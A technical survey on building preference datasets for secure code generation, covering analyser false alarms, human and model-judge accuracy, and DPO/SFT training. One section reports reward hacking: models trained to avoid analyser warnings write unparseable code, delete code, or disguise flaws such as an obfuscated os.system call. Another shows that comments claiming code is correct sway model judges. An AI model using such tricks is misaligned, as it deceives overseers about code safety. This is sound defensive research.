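About 60% of the pairs are right, 35% show no real difference and just under 5% are reversed. Either halving the false alarms or raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would increase the share of right pairs to about 71%.

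In general, let $p$ be the share of flagged responses that are vulnerable and $q$ the share of cleared responses that are vulnerable. Then

$$\text{right} = p(1-q), \qquad \text{reversed} = (1-p)\,q$$

and the remaining pairs show no real difference. The same calculation with the measured rates gives worse results.

| Rates from | Right | No real difference | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 45% | 44% | 11% |
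| Semgrep (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 36% | 49% | 14% |
| Static queries (*A.S.E 2.0*) | 33% | 59% | 8% |

In *A.S.E 2.0*, 87% of the analyser's flags were right, but the paper's figures imply that attacks succeeded against about three quarters of all the programs, including 62% of those that the analyser cleared. Most pairs of a cleared and a flagged program therefore contain two vulnerable programs. When a model writes a lot of insecure code, the chosen program needs more checking than the rejected one.

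A static analyser's errors are systematic. If a rule wrongly flags one way of writing code, it does so every time, so code written that way keeps ending up on the rejected side and the model learns to avoid it. Random errors would also produce pairs without a real difference, but they would do less harm because they would partly cancel out.

ProSec pairs a flagged program with a repaired version of the same program. This probably leaves fewer reversed pairs, since most of the program stays the same. With the invented rates, though, 28% of the rejected responses would still be safe.

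### Remedies and their cost

The easiest remedy is to run several analysers. Bandit and Semgrep together took 77 seconds for the 1,355 files that Pourleyli and colleagues started with (CodeQL is considerably slower). If a single warning is enough to reject a response, there will be many false alarms. In Xiong and Zhang's test, 98.3% of the safe programs drew a warning from at least one of four analysers. It is better to reject a response only if every analyser flags it and to choose one only if none does. Firouzi and Ghafari's rates imply that this rule, applied to CodeQL and Semgrep, would order 53% of pairs correctly and reverse 7%, while leaving about 30% of the responses unused. That is only modestly better than either tool alone, because the tools make many of the same mistakes. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube shared 710 false alarms that Joern did not raise.

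Exploit tests, like the path-traversal attack described earlier, give the strongest evidence. *CWEval* (2025) uses such tests in place of an analyser, measuring running time to detect denial of service, memory access to detect memory errors, and changes to stored data to detect SQL injection. Having a model write and run the attacks is slow. In the study by Pourleyli and colleagues, a typical attempt took 25 seconds and 33,000 tokens, and each suspected flaw got five attempts. The whole process, including the search for suspected flaws, took almost 29 hours. More than half of these flaws were never triggered. A failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe, so it is a weak reason to choose a response.

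A language model can also review each warning and dismiss the false ones. Xiong and Zhang tested this on two samples of 50 CodeQL warnings from real projects, one in Java and one in C and C++. The models ran in OpenHands or SWE-agent, which let them search a project's files and run commands. The last column is calculated from their published percentages.

| Reviewer | Warnings | False alarms recognised | Real flaws dismissed |
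|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | Java | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | Java | 68% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | Java | 39% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | Java | 64% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | C and C++ | 95% | 4% |

GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms, largely because it dismissed most warnings, including two thirds of the real ones. This matters less for preference pairs if the builder discards responses with dismissed warnings instead of moving them to the chosen side. The samples are small, and newer models may do better. On the C and C++ warnings, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised only 36% of the false alarms when it couldn't explore the project, so a reviewer may help much less with isolated snippets. Reviewing warnings also doesn't find flaws that the analyser missed.

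A trained model can replace the analyser. The reward model in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* caught 81% of flaws on average across four datasets, but 41% of its flags were wrong. The labels in one dataset, ProSec, came from a static analyser, so results on that dataset measure agreement with an analyser.

Manual checking is too slow for a whole dataset. One experienced annotator needed about 20 hours for 48 of the Java warnings, or 25 minutes each. Checking a sample is feasible but gives an imprecise estimate. Of the 50 Java warnings, 31 were false, so the true share of false warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 75%. It is probably best to check warnings rule by rule, because a few rules produce most of them. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted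 the model. Checking a dozen warnings from each of those would be enough to find a rule that is nearly always wrong, like the one about 0.0.0.0, and turn it off. The builder should also check some cleared responses, since $q$ matters as much as $p$.

A sensible combination is to run two analysers on everything, write exploit tests for weaknesses that are easy to attack automatically, have a model review the remaining warnings, and use the manual sample to estimate how much noise is left.

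### Code that satisfies only the analyser

If training rewards the absence of warnings, a model can learn to avoid warnings without removing the flaws. The crudest way is to write code that the analyser can't parse, since the analyser may then report nothing, which looks the same as a clean result. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, models trained only on the tokens that differ between secure and insecure code began to produce incoherent programs, some of which didn't parse. The paper's solution was to also train the model to reproduce the rest of the secure program.

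A model can also avoid an analyser's warnings by leaving code out, as in some of the repairs described earlier. To prevent this, *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* adds a length reward during reinforcement learning. A program earns the full length reward if it has at most 30% fewer or 50% more lines than the original model's answer, which leaves room for an added check. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found the same kind of deletion, along with junk code and ignored instructions, in programs that had worked until a security method broke them.

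A subtler way is to keep the flaw and change its appearance. This invented example runs a shell command without naming `os.system`:

```python
run = getattr(os, "sys" + "tem")
run("ls " + folder)
```

Code can pass a rule that searches for `os.system` and still let a user add a second command to a folder name. It can also contain something that only looks like protection, such as a `sanitize` function that removes the wrong characters. *A.S.E 2.0* found that scoring by static analysis alone would have favoured methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns.

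*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* shows that analyser warnings can fall sharply without a rise in the share of programs that both work and are judged secure. One repair method prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to rewrite its RiskyPy programs until Semgrep gave no warnings. The share of flagged programs fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but the share that worked and were judged secure also fell, from 31.5% to 27.4%. More than half of the final programs were broken. Across four methods and three models, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, but the share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only two.

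Broken code inflates published results in the same way. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* reports that CodeQL rated 54.6% of SafeCoder's output and 66.3% of SVEN's as secure. When programs also had to pass their tests and every other analyser's checks, the figures fell to 10.2% and 7.0%.

Dataset builders can remove most of the empty and broken programs by requiring each program to pass tests, provided the tests also cover the risky part of the task. Disguised flaws pass such tests, and the surest way to find them is to attack the code.

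## How far human annotators and model judges can be trusted

When no tool or attack can determine a label, a programmer or a language model has to read the code and choose. Programmers tend to overlook details. Models often justify a wrong choice with false claims about the code, and adding a comment or swapping the order of the two samples can reverse their choice.

### What 18 developers got right

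Liu and colleagues recruited 18 software developers to measure how accurately people label pairs that already have a reference answer. Two thirds had a computer science degree and 95% had programmed for more than two years. Three developers labelled each pair, and the majority decided. The reference answers came from tests for correctness, a count of processor instructions for efficiency, and a static analyser for security. A tie counted as half right.

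| Criterion | Pairs | Accuracy, with ties half right | Called equal | Accuracy when developers chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. The 87% for security, mentioned earlier in the discussion of ties, is about 47 right answers and 7 wrong ones.

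The last column matters most to a builder who drops ties. By that measure, efficiency labels are the worst, with more than a fifth of them wrong. The problem with security is that three quarters of the work produces no label.

The security figures also depend on the analyser that produced the reference answers. As the previous section explained, some of its warnings may concern code that nobody could exploit, and in those cases "equal" was the right answer. The 59.7% therefore measures how often the developers agreed with the analyser, and their true accuracy could be higher.

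No developer reported low confidence on any of the three criteria. The share reporting "very high" confidence was 32% for correctness, 19% for security and 11% for efficiency. Liu and colleagues were surprised that developers felt surer about security than about efficiency, since they scored lower on security. But on the pairs where developers chose a side, accuracy followed the same order as confidence. Developers were also confident about the ties, so their confidence can't be used to identify the flaws they missed.

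Developers took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, and more than 26 minutes in 1% of cases. Pairs for efficiency and security took about 9 minutes, and pairs for correctness 6.8. Three developers therefore spend a combined 23.4 minutes on each pair, which Liu and colleagues price at about $6.10 using California's minimum wage. Ten thousand pairs would take 3,900 hours and cost $61,000 at that wage, and experienced programmers earn much more. If only a quarter of the security pairs yield a label, each usable pair costs at least $23.

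In one security pair, all three developers preferred the vulnerable program. Both programs pass a process number to the Unix command `ps`, one through `os.popen` and the other through `subprocess.run` without a shell. As in the earlier `file_type` example, only the `os.popen` version is open to command injection.

In one correctness pair, the task was to count certain lower-case letters. All three developers missed the word "lower-case", although every model in the comparison accounted for it. In another, the developers couldn't tell the two programs apart because they behaved differently only when the input was zero.

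### Agreement and kappa

Most datasets have no reference answers, so a builder can only check whether annotators agree with each other. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same answer. It can be high for an uninteresting reason, for instance because both annotators nearly always answer "equal". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

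Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of the two annotators' answers in category $k$. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both gave their usual mix of answers in random order.

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 security pairs and judge whether the programs in each pair differ in security. The table shows two invented outcomes, with the disagreements split evenly.

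| | Mixed pairs | Mostly ties |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "different" | 46 | 2 |
| Both answer "equal" | 46 | 90 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the column with mostly ties, each annotator answers "equal" 94 times and "different" 6 times. Chance agreement is then $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$, and kappa is $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887) = 0.29$.

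The low value is a useful warning. At least one annotator saw a difference in ten of those pairs, the only ones that could enter a preference dataset, and both saw it in only two. The 92% raw agreement comes mostly from the other ninety pairs, where neither annotator saw a difference.

Kappa depends on the mix of answers, so values from datasets with different shares of ties are hard to compare. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, and annotators can agree on the wrong answer, as the three developers who chose `os.popen` did.

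For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. With linear weights on a scale from 1 to 10, identical ratings get full credit, and each point of difference subtracts one ninth of full credit, so ratings nine points apart get none.

### When three points apart counts as agreement

The definition of agreement can matter more than the choice of statistic. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, trained small code models on preference pairs and had a model judge rate the results from 1 to 10 for readability, style, efficiency, explanation and instruction following. To validate the judge, they rated responses to 200 problems by hand, 40 for each quality, and compared their ratings with those of three models. They computed a linearly weighted kappa at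 three levels of tolerance.

| Judge | Kappa, within 1 point | Kappa, within 2 points | Kappa, within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

GPT-3.5 came closest to the human ratings at every level, so Sivapiran and Uddin used it throughout their study. It agreed with the human annotator 85% of the time at a tolerance of three points.

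A three-point tolerance is wide on a ten-point scale. Two people rating at random would land within three points of each other 58% of the time, and within one point 28% of the time. An agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.64 imply, by the standard kappa formula, a chance agreement of about 59%, close to the 58% expected from random ratings. Much of the 85% therefore comes from the wide tolerance.

For preference pairs, there is a worse problem. Say a human and a judge rate two responses as follows:

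| Response | Human | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Both differences are within the tolerance, so agreement is 100%. But the human rates Y clearly higher and the judge rates X clearly higher, so the label is reversed.

Conversely, a judge that always rates three points lower than the human would fail a one-point test on every response but still put every pair in the right order. GPT-4-turbo's lower kappa may partly reflect stricter scoring, which would not harm the labels. So this validation doesn't show which of the three models would label pairs best. A direct test would measure how often the human and the judge prefer the same response when comparing the same pairs.

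The largest average gain in the study was 1.11 points, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO, well inside the three-point tolerance. The gain could still be real, because the average covers 500 problems and random errors in single ratings largely cancel out over that many. A consistent bias wouldn't cancel out, for example if the judge overrates long explanations and training makes explanations longer. A preference label rests on only two ratings, so even random errors have little chance to cancel out. The human ratings used for validation also seem to come from one annotator, so it is unknown how closely a second would have agreed.

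### Model judges on pairs with a known answer

Liu and colleagues gave the pairs from their human study to language models as well. The best model differed by criterion.

| Criterion | Three developers | Best model | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 68.9% | Llama-3.1-405B |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 81.2% | Mistral Large 2 |
| Security | 59.7% | 99.5% | Mistral Large 2 |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better on correctness. The near-perfect security score comes from pairs whose flaws were found by an analyser, so most of the flaws can be recognised from a single suspicious call or an outdated algorithm. A judge that knows the same patterns will agree with the analyser almost every time. The score therefore gives little information about flaws the analyser would never have flagged, such as a missing ownership check.

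Some judges also score low because they often make no choice, even though the choices they do make are usually right. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3% on security, but it made no choice in more than half of the pairs. Its published scores imply that it was right about 97% of the time when it did choose.

The models' errors on correctness look different from the developers'. One task was to extend a text to the shortest possible palindrome, and the two programs differed only in the direction of a search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the correct program on the false grounds that it would sometimes miss the longest palindrome at the end of the text. DeepSeek V2.5 rejected it for an indexing error that cannot occur. All three developers chose the correct program. According to Liu and colleagues, the models tend to focus on one fragment or edge case and overlook how the rest of the function handles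 it.

Weaker judges also tend to be lenient. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues of models used to judge generated code and code summaries. Large commercial models such as GPT-4-turbo were the most reliable, while smaller ones often accepted incorrect code and misranked summaries.

The main attraction of a model judge is its price. Liu and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-405B costs roughly six cents per pair, about a hundredth of what three developers cost. That is cheap enough to ask several judges, or to ask the same one twice.

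### What comments do to a preference model

Comments can lower a judge's accuracy even though they don't change what the code does. In an earlier comparison, the CodeFavor models by Liu and colleagues were less accurate on average when only their training code had comments. Two further variants had comments in the test code.

| Model | Comments seen in | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
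|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | neither | 63.0 | 68.8 | 95.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | testing only | 59.1 | 69.3 | 95.7 | 74.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | training and testing | 52.1 | 64.5 | 94.7 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 7B | neither | 59.5 | 69.3 | 91.8 | 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B | testing only | 53.3 | 67.6 | 90.3 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 7B | training and testing | 60.5 | 67.6 | 79.2 | 69.1 |

When comments appeared only in the test code, accuracy on correctness fell by 4 to 6 points and accuracy on the other criteria hardly changed. When comments also appeared in the training code, average accuracy fell further, but the losses varied by model and criterion. Mistral Nemo fell almost to chance on correctness, while Mistral 7B lost more than 12 points on security and none on correctness.

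Liu and colleagues suspect that model judges favour their own style and so prefer faulty code with good-looking comments. This is plausible for correctness, because models wrote the wrong programs in that part of the benchmark but not the correct ones, so a comment in fluent model prose would nearly always belong to a wrong program. The effect could be smaller in a dataset where models write both responses.

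### Cues that change a verdict

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested such influences one at a time. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, for a total of 2,000 programs. They removed all comments, then made a single change that did not affect the program's behaviour. Six judges decided whether each program was correct. These are the results for two of the judges on the Python programs, in percent.

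| Change | GPT-4o: correct code accepted | GPT-4o: wrong code rejected | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct code accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash: wrong code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| Comment calls the code correct | 92.2 | 51.0 | 88.1 | 51.8 |
| Comment claims an expert author | 84.6 | 60.8 | 81.3 | 60.2 |
| Comment claims a beginner | 79.6 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 67.8 |
| Comment describes another task | 60.5 | 82.5 | 68.8 | 76.5 |
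| Variable names become random letters | 87.3 | 55.4 | 84.3 | 51.8 |
| Added function that nothing calls | 77.7 | 67.2 | 81.6 | 56.8 |

A comment saying that the code is correct made both judges more likely to accept programs, whether correct or incorrect. The effect was larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accepted 82.8% of the correct Python programs with the comment and 64.2% without it. Random 24-letter variable names had a similar effect, perhaps because a judge that can't follow the code tends to accept it. Moon and colleagues found that even two-letter names made acceptance more likely, and longer names had a larger effect. An unused function made GPT-4o stricter on the Python programs and Gemini more lenient, so a cue doesn't necessarily affect every judge the same way.

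The largest drop, 26.7 points, came from comments that describe the wrong task. The judges had to decide whether the program works, which a comment can't affect. A judge of readability would be right to mark such a comment down, since it misleads the reader.

If only one response in a pair contains a comment claiming the code is correct, that comment can decide the label. A code model trained on those labels would learn to add such comments, because that is far easier than improving the code. Moon and colleagues found that the biases remained even when the judge wrote test cases before giving its verdict, so it is better to run test cases when they are available.

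The cue can also come from the instructions around the code. Zhao and colleagues used 5,352 pairs of responses from CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark for model judges. Tests had already established which response in each pair was better. They added a one-sentence note about each response to the prompt and left the responses unchanged. The notes were meant to favour whichever response came first. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 2,103 pairs of generated programs.

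| What the note claims about the response shown first | Accuracy when that response is correct | Accuracy when the other is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| It is a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| It has a confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| It gives step-by-step reasoning | 74.4% | 69.8% |
| It follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 90% of developers preferred its style | 61.3% | 76.0% |
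| It is longer and more detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

Most of the effect of these notes doesn't show up in average accuracy, which over both columns is 71.5% without a note and 71.1% when the note calls the response a refined revision. Yet the judge picked the response shown first in about 46% of cases without the note and 56% with it. Notes claiming that the response was popular or more detailed backfired, making the judge less likely to pick it.

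A note telling the judge which answer is a revision matters most for preference data, because many pairs consist of a draft and its revision. A judge given this note will tend to rate the revision as better. On the hardest program repairs, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.7% when the note labelled the wrong answer as the revision. The model arguably had no reason to discount the note, which is a good argument for leaving such information out of the prompt.

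The general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of inputs, compared with 99% for a version specialised in code. An accuracy of 67.5% is impossible if missing verdicts count as errors, so the published figures must exclude them, and the judge may have answered the easier pairs. But the effect also appears beyond small models: a GPT judge's accuracy on unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note described the correct response as full of rich formatting and trivia.

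### Where judges and developers want different things

Tests or an analyser could supply the answer for the pairs discussed so far, but there is no such answer for a developer's preference. The best available reference is what developers choose while they work. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected about 500 such choices, excluding ties, in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing selected code on instruction, and asking for code in a chat. Their framework, TRACE, compares these choices with the verdicts of 13 judges, most of which received each pair in both orders.

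| Setting | Judge that matched developers best | Usable, consistent verdicts | Match with the developer on those pairs | Match between other people and the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 68% | 83% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic (70B) | 57% | 56% | 67% |
| Chat | Selene 1 (70B) | 36% | 67% | 70% |

The column of consistent verdicts is calculated from two published accuracy figures, assuming that a verdict counted as wrong if it changed when the order of the pair was swapped. In chat, Selene 1 gave a usable label for barely a third of the pairs. GPT-5 mini matched developers almost as often (66%) and was consistent on 88% of the pairs, so a builder would do better with it.

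Asking a model judge about each pair in both orders removes unstable labels, but the stable ones can still be poor. GPT-5 was consistent on 76% of the editing pairs and agreed with the developer on only 53% of those, little better than chance. The prompts had also told the judges to ignore length and avoid position bias, but the position bias evidently persisted.

The human column is based on only 30 pairs per setting. With a sample that small, a match of 70% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so the table doesn't establish that people predict a developer's choice in chat better than a good model judge does. It does suggest a limit on how well others can predict that choice. If other programmers match the developer on only two thirds of the edits, part of each choice is personal taste or knowledge of the project, as with the experts who disagreed about comments.

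To find out why judges and developers differ, Mittal and colleagues built a list of qualities for each setting, partly from a model's descriptions of the pairs and partly from engineers' comments. Another model then marked which response did better on each quality. From these marks they fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i s_i\Big)$$

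Here $s_i$ is 1 if response A does better on quality $i$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\beta_i$ measures how much quality $i$ affects the choice. If the developers' weight for clarity were 0.8 and a judge's were 0.2, a response that was better only in clarity would win 69% of the time with developers and 55% with the judge.

Model judges and developers gave significantly different weights to eight qualities. In code completion, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code fits the required logic and too little to whether it is explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations, while developers wanted solutions suited to their particular problem.

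One completion task is to compute, for each day, how many days in a row a share's price had been no higher than on that day. One version handles the first day in a separate line, and the other handles it inside the loop. The developer chose the version with the separate line. Of the eight judges whose verdict didn't depend on the order in which the versions were shown, five chose the shorter version, without the separate line.

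Those five judges may not have been wrong. They saw the surrounding file but not the team's habits, and a different developer might have sided with them. Models also proposed many of the qualities and did all of the marking, so the weights may reflect how the models interpret "clear". The comparison does show that a judge's preferences are consistent and that training on its labels would spread them.

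A high score on a general benchmark for judges doesn't guarantee that a model judges code reliably. Skywork Critic scores 93.3% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, but its 56% was the highest score in the editing table. Long inputs can also make a judge less reliable. Selene 1 gave a consistent verdict that matched the developer's for 47% of the completions that fitted within its input limit, but for only 18% of those that had to be cut short.

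### A labelling procedure

None of these studies tested a complete procedure, but their results suggest using human annotators where their labels are worth the cost, and model judges where someone has measured their accuracy.

1. **Write a rubric for one criterion at a time.** It should ask a question that a reader can answer from the code. For readability, this could be: "Which version would let a Python programmer who doesn't know the project explain sooner what the function returns?" For security, it should name the weakness and ask which values an attacker controls and where they end up. Add two solved examples, one of them a tie.

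2. **Remove cues.** Strip comments unless they are part of the criterion. Delete author names, claims of correctness and any sign of which response is the revision. Check that the prompt and both responses fit into the judge's input limit.

3. **Offer four answers:** A, B, "equal" and "can't tell". An annotator who has checked both programs and found the same protection should answer "equal". Someone who doesn't know what `os.popen` does should answer "can't tell", so that the pair goes to a person who does.

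4. **Ask the judge in both orders** and keep the label only if it names the same response both times. For people, shuffle the order from pair to pair. Mittal and colleagues took a similar precaution with their completions: they kept only cases where the developer had accepted the option shown second, because some users accept whatever comes first without comparing.

5. **Send security pairs to specialists,** preferably after an analyser and any available attack tests have run. General developers produced a label for only a quarter of such pairs. A specialist should write down an input that breaks the rejected response, which someone else can then run.

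6. **Have two people label the same random sample** without seeing each other's answers or the judge's. Three hundred pairs at 7.8 minutes each take two people 78 hours between them. Report raw agreement, kappa and the share of ties separately for each criterion.

7. **Mix in pairs with a proven answer,** such as a path-traversal flaw that a test has already exploited. They measure accuracy, which agreement between annotators can't.

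8. **Compare the judge with the people on the same pairs.** Count how often it chooses the side on which both people agreed. If it does so for 85% of 250 pairs, the true figure is probably between 81% and 89%. Then add a comment such as "correct code" to the losing side of a hundred pairs and see how many verdicts change.

The builder should decide how to resolve disagreements before labelling starts, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever rule keeps the most pairs.

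| Annotators' answers | What to do with a security pair | What to do with a readability pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | keep | keep |
| One chooses A, the other "equal" | ask a specialist for an attack, otherwise drop | treat as a tie |
| One chooses A, the other B | ask a specialist for an attack, otherwise drop | drop, or add the missing context to the prompt |
| At least one "can't tell" | ask a specialist | ask another reader, or drop |

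The columns differ because a security dispute usually has an answer that someone can demonstrate, and a working attack would settle it more reliably than a third vote. In a readability dispute, both people may be right about what suits them, so a third vote would only record which preference is more common among the annotators.

Adding judges can help in the same limited way. If three judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 78% of the time. Real judges share biases, such as how much weight they give to explanations in chat, and a majority vote doesn't correct those. It is better to use judges from different developers, keep only the pairs on which they all agree, and have people check a sample of those pairs.

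A model judge can agree well enough with human annotators on one criterion but not on another, so teams should decide whether to use it separately for each criterion. If it matches people on 95% of the pairs about missing input checks but on 60% of those about naming, it can label the input-check pairs, and the budget for human labelling can go to the naming pairs.

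## Training on the pairs while keeping the code working

Preference training can make a model write fewer working programs, even when the labels are correct. DPO on the CodeUltraFeedback pairs had this effect on CodeLlama after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One possible cause is that DPO doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely. Several newer methods therefore add an SFT loss to the preference loss.

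### Why the chosen response can become less likely

Yin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that can give only three responses to a prompt. The training data contains one pair, in which the first response is chosen over the second.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A result with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
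| The only result with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the DPO result, the log-ratio of the chosen response is $\ln(0.2/0.3) = -0.41$, so the response has become less likely. But as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, its log-ratio falls without limit, so the margin between the two log-ratios grows without limit and the loss approaches zero. The third response is in no pair, so DPO does not constrain it.

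Suppose the request is for `find_user`, the chosen response uses a query parameter, and the rejected one joins strings with `+`. The third response could build the query like this:

```python
query = f"SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
```

This is vulnerable to the same injection attack. The share of the model's responses that were vulnerable rose from 70% before training to 80% afterwards, even though the label was correct and the loss was zero.

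DPO allows this result but doesn't require it, since probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 would also give zero loss. Yin and colleagues trained three small models on 2,500 pairs. Every 100 updates, they measured the probability of the chosen and rejected responses from 500 of those pairs, along with variants of them. SFT made the chosen responses more likely. DPO made all the tracked responses less likely, especially the rejected ones and their close variants. The chosen responses became less likely under DPO even when SFT had come first. The lost probability moved to whichever response was already most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect.

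Similarity between the two responses in a pair probably contributes. If they share most of their code, an update that makes one less likely tends to affect the other too. Security pairs that differ only by small edits are therefore especially prone to this.

Squeezing can also help. If the model's most likely program is faster than the chosen one, DPO moves probability towards better code than the dataset contains. Squeezing does harm when the most likely program is broken or has the flaw that the pairs should remove. A developer can watch for squeezing by tracking the log-probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs. If it falls, it is worth generating some programs and running their tests, since the log-probability doesn't show where the lost probability went.

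### Mixing SFT and DPO

Yin and colleagues expected SFT alone to be enough for criteria with a verifiable best answer, and SFT followed by DPO to work better for the others. To spare developers this choice, they also proposed a loss that mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right)$$

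The weight $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the chosen response. While that response is unlikely, $\alpha$ is small and the model mostly learns to reproduce the response. As the response becomes more likely, $\alpha$ grows and DPO has more influence on training.

Yin and colleagues expect SFT to dominate early in training. That may not hold for code, because its tokens are fairly predictable. If a model starts with an average log-probability of −0.4 per token, then $\alpha = e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, so DPO has two thirds of the weight from the start.

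Every method was tested on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the published results. The security figure is the percentage of programs judged secure. For every other criterion, the figure is the percentage of 500 problems for which at least one of five solutions passed all the tests and met the criterion.

| Criterion | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Mixed loss |
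|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Security | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Code smells | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| Complexity | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 12.6 |

Under Yin and colleagues' classification, the first three criteria have a verifiable best answer, and the prediction holds for them. SFT did best on correctness and code smells, and adding DPO hardly changed security. On this measure, the prediction mostly fails for the other three. Of these, adding DPO after SFT improved only conciseness, by less than half a point, or about two problems per model.

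DPO looks better when measured only on solutions that pass the tests. After SFT and DPO, a larger share of these working solutions was more concise than the reference solution in all six models, and a larger share was more efficient in five. For complexity, Yin and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two measures to DPO reducing the number of working solutions.

The abstract of their paper overstates the results when it describes the mixed loss as consistently matching or surpassing the other strategies. The mixed loss did worse than SFT on code smells in all six models. On correctness, it did worse in four models and tied in the other two. It had the best averages for efficiency and conciseness, so it is most promising where there may be better answers than the chosen ones.

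DPO alone raised security by less than 2 points, compared with nearly 14 for SFT. The rejected programs were contest solutions with planted weaknesses, and learning to avoid those may not help a model avoid the flaws it would introduce itself. The SFT gain may be overstated, because the security test doesn't check whether the programs work. A model trained on contest solutions could have learned to write simpler programs, in which an analyser finds less to flag.

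Training on the correctness pairs took 122 minutes with SFT, 219 with the mixed loss and 344 with SFT followed by DPO. Average memory use was 76 GB for SFT and about 101 GB for the methods that include DPO.

### Applying the preference loss only where the code differs

In a security pair, a few tokens may separate the vulnerable program from the secure one. Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, applies the preference loss only to those tokens. It works in three steps:

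1. Use SFT to train the model to write a short explanation of the likely weakness, followed by the secure program.
2. Split both programs in a pair into tokens, compare them with Python's `difflib` library, and mark the tokens that differ.
3. Apply a preference loss based on SimPO to the marked tokens, and train the model to reproduce the rest of the chosen response by SFT.

Let $m_t$ be 1 if token $t$ is marked and 0 if it isn't, and let $\ell_t(y)$ be the log-probability of token $t$ in response $y$, given everything before it. The lead of the chosen response is then

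$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t m_t\,\ell_t(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t m_t\,\ell_t(y_l)$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \lambda\sum_t (1-m_t)\,\ell_t(y_w)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target margin, as in SimPO, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the SFT term. The explanation is the same for both programs, so none of its tokens are marked and the SFT term applies to all of them.

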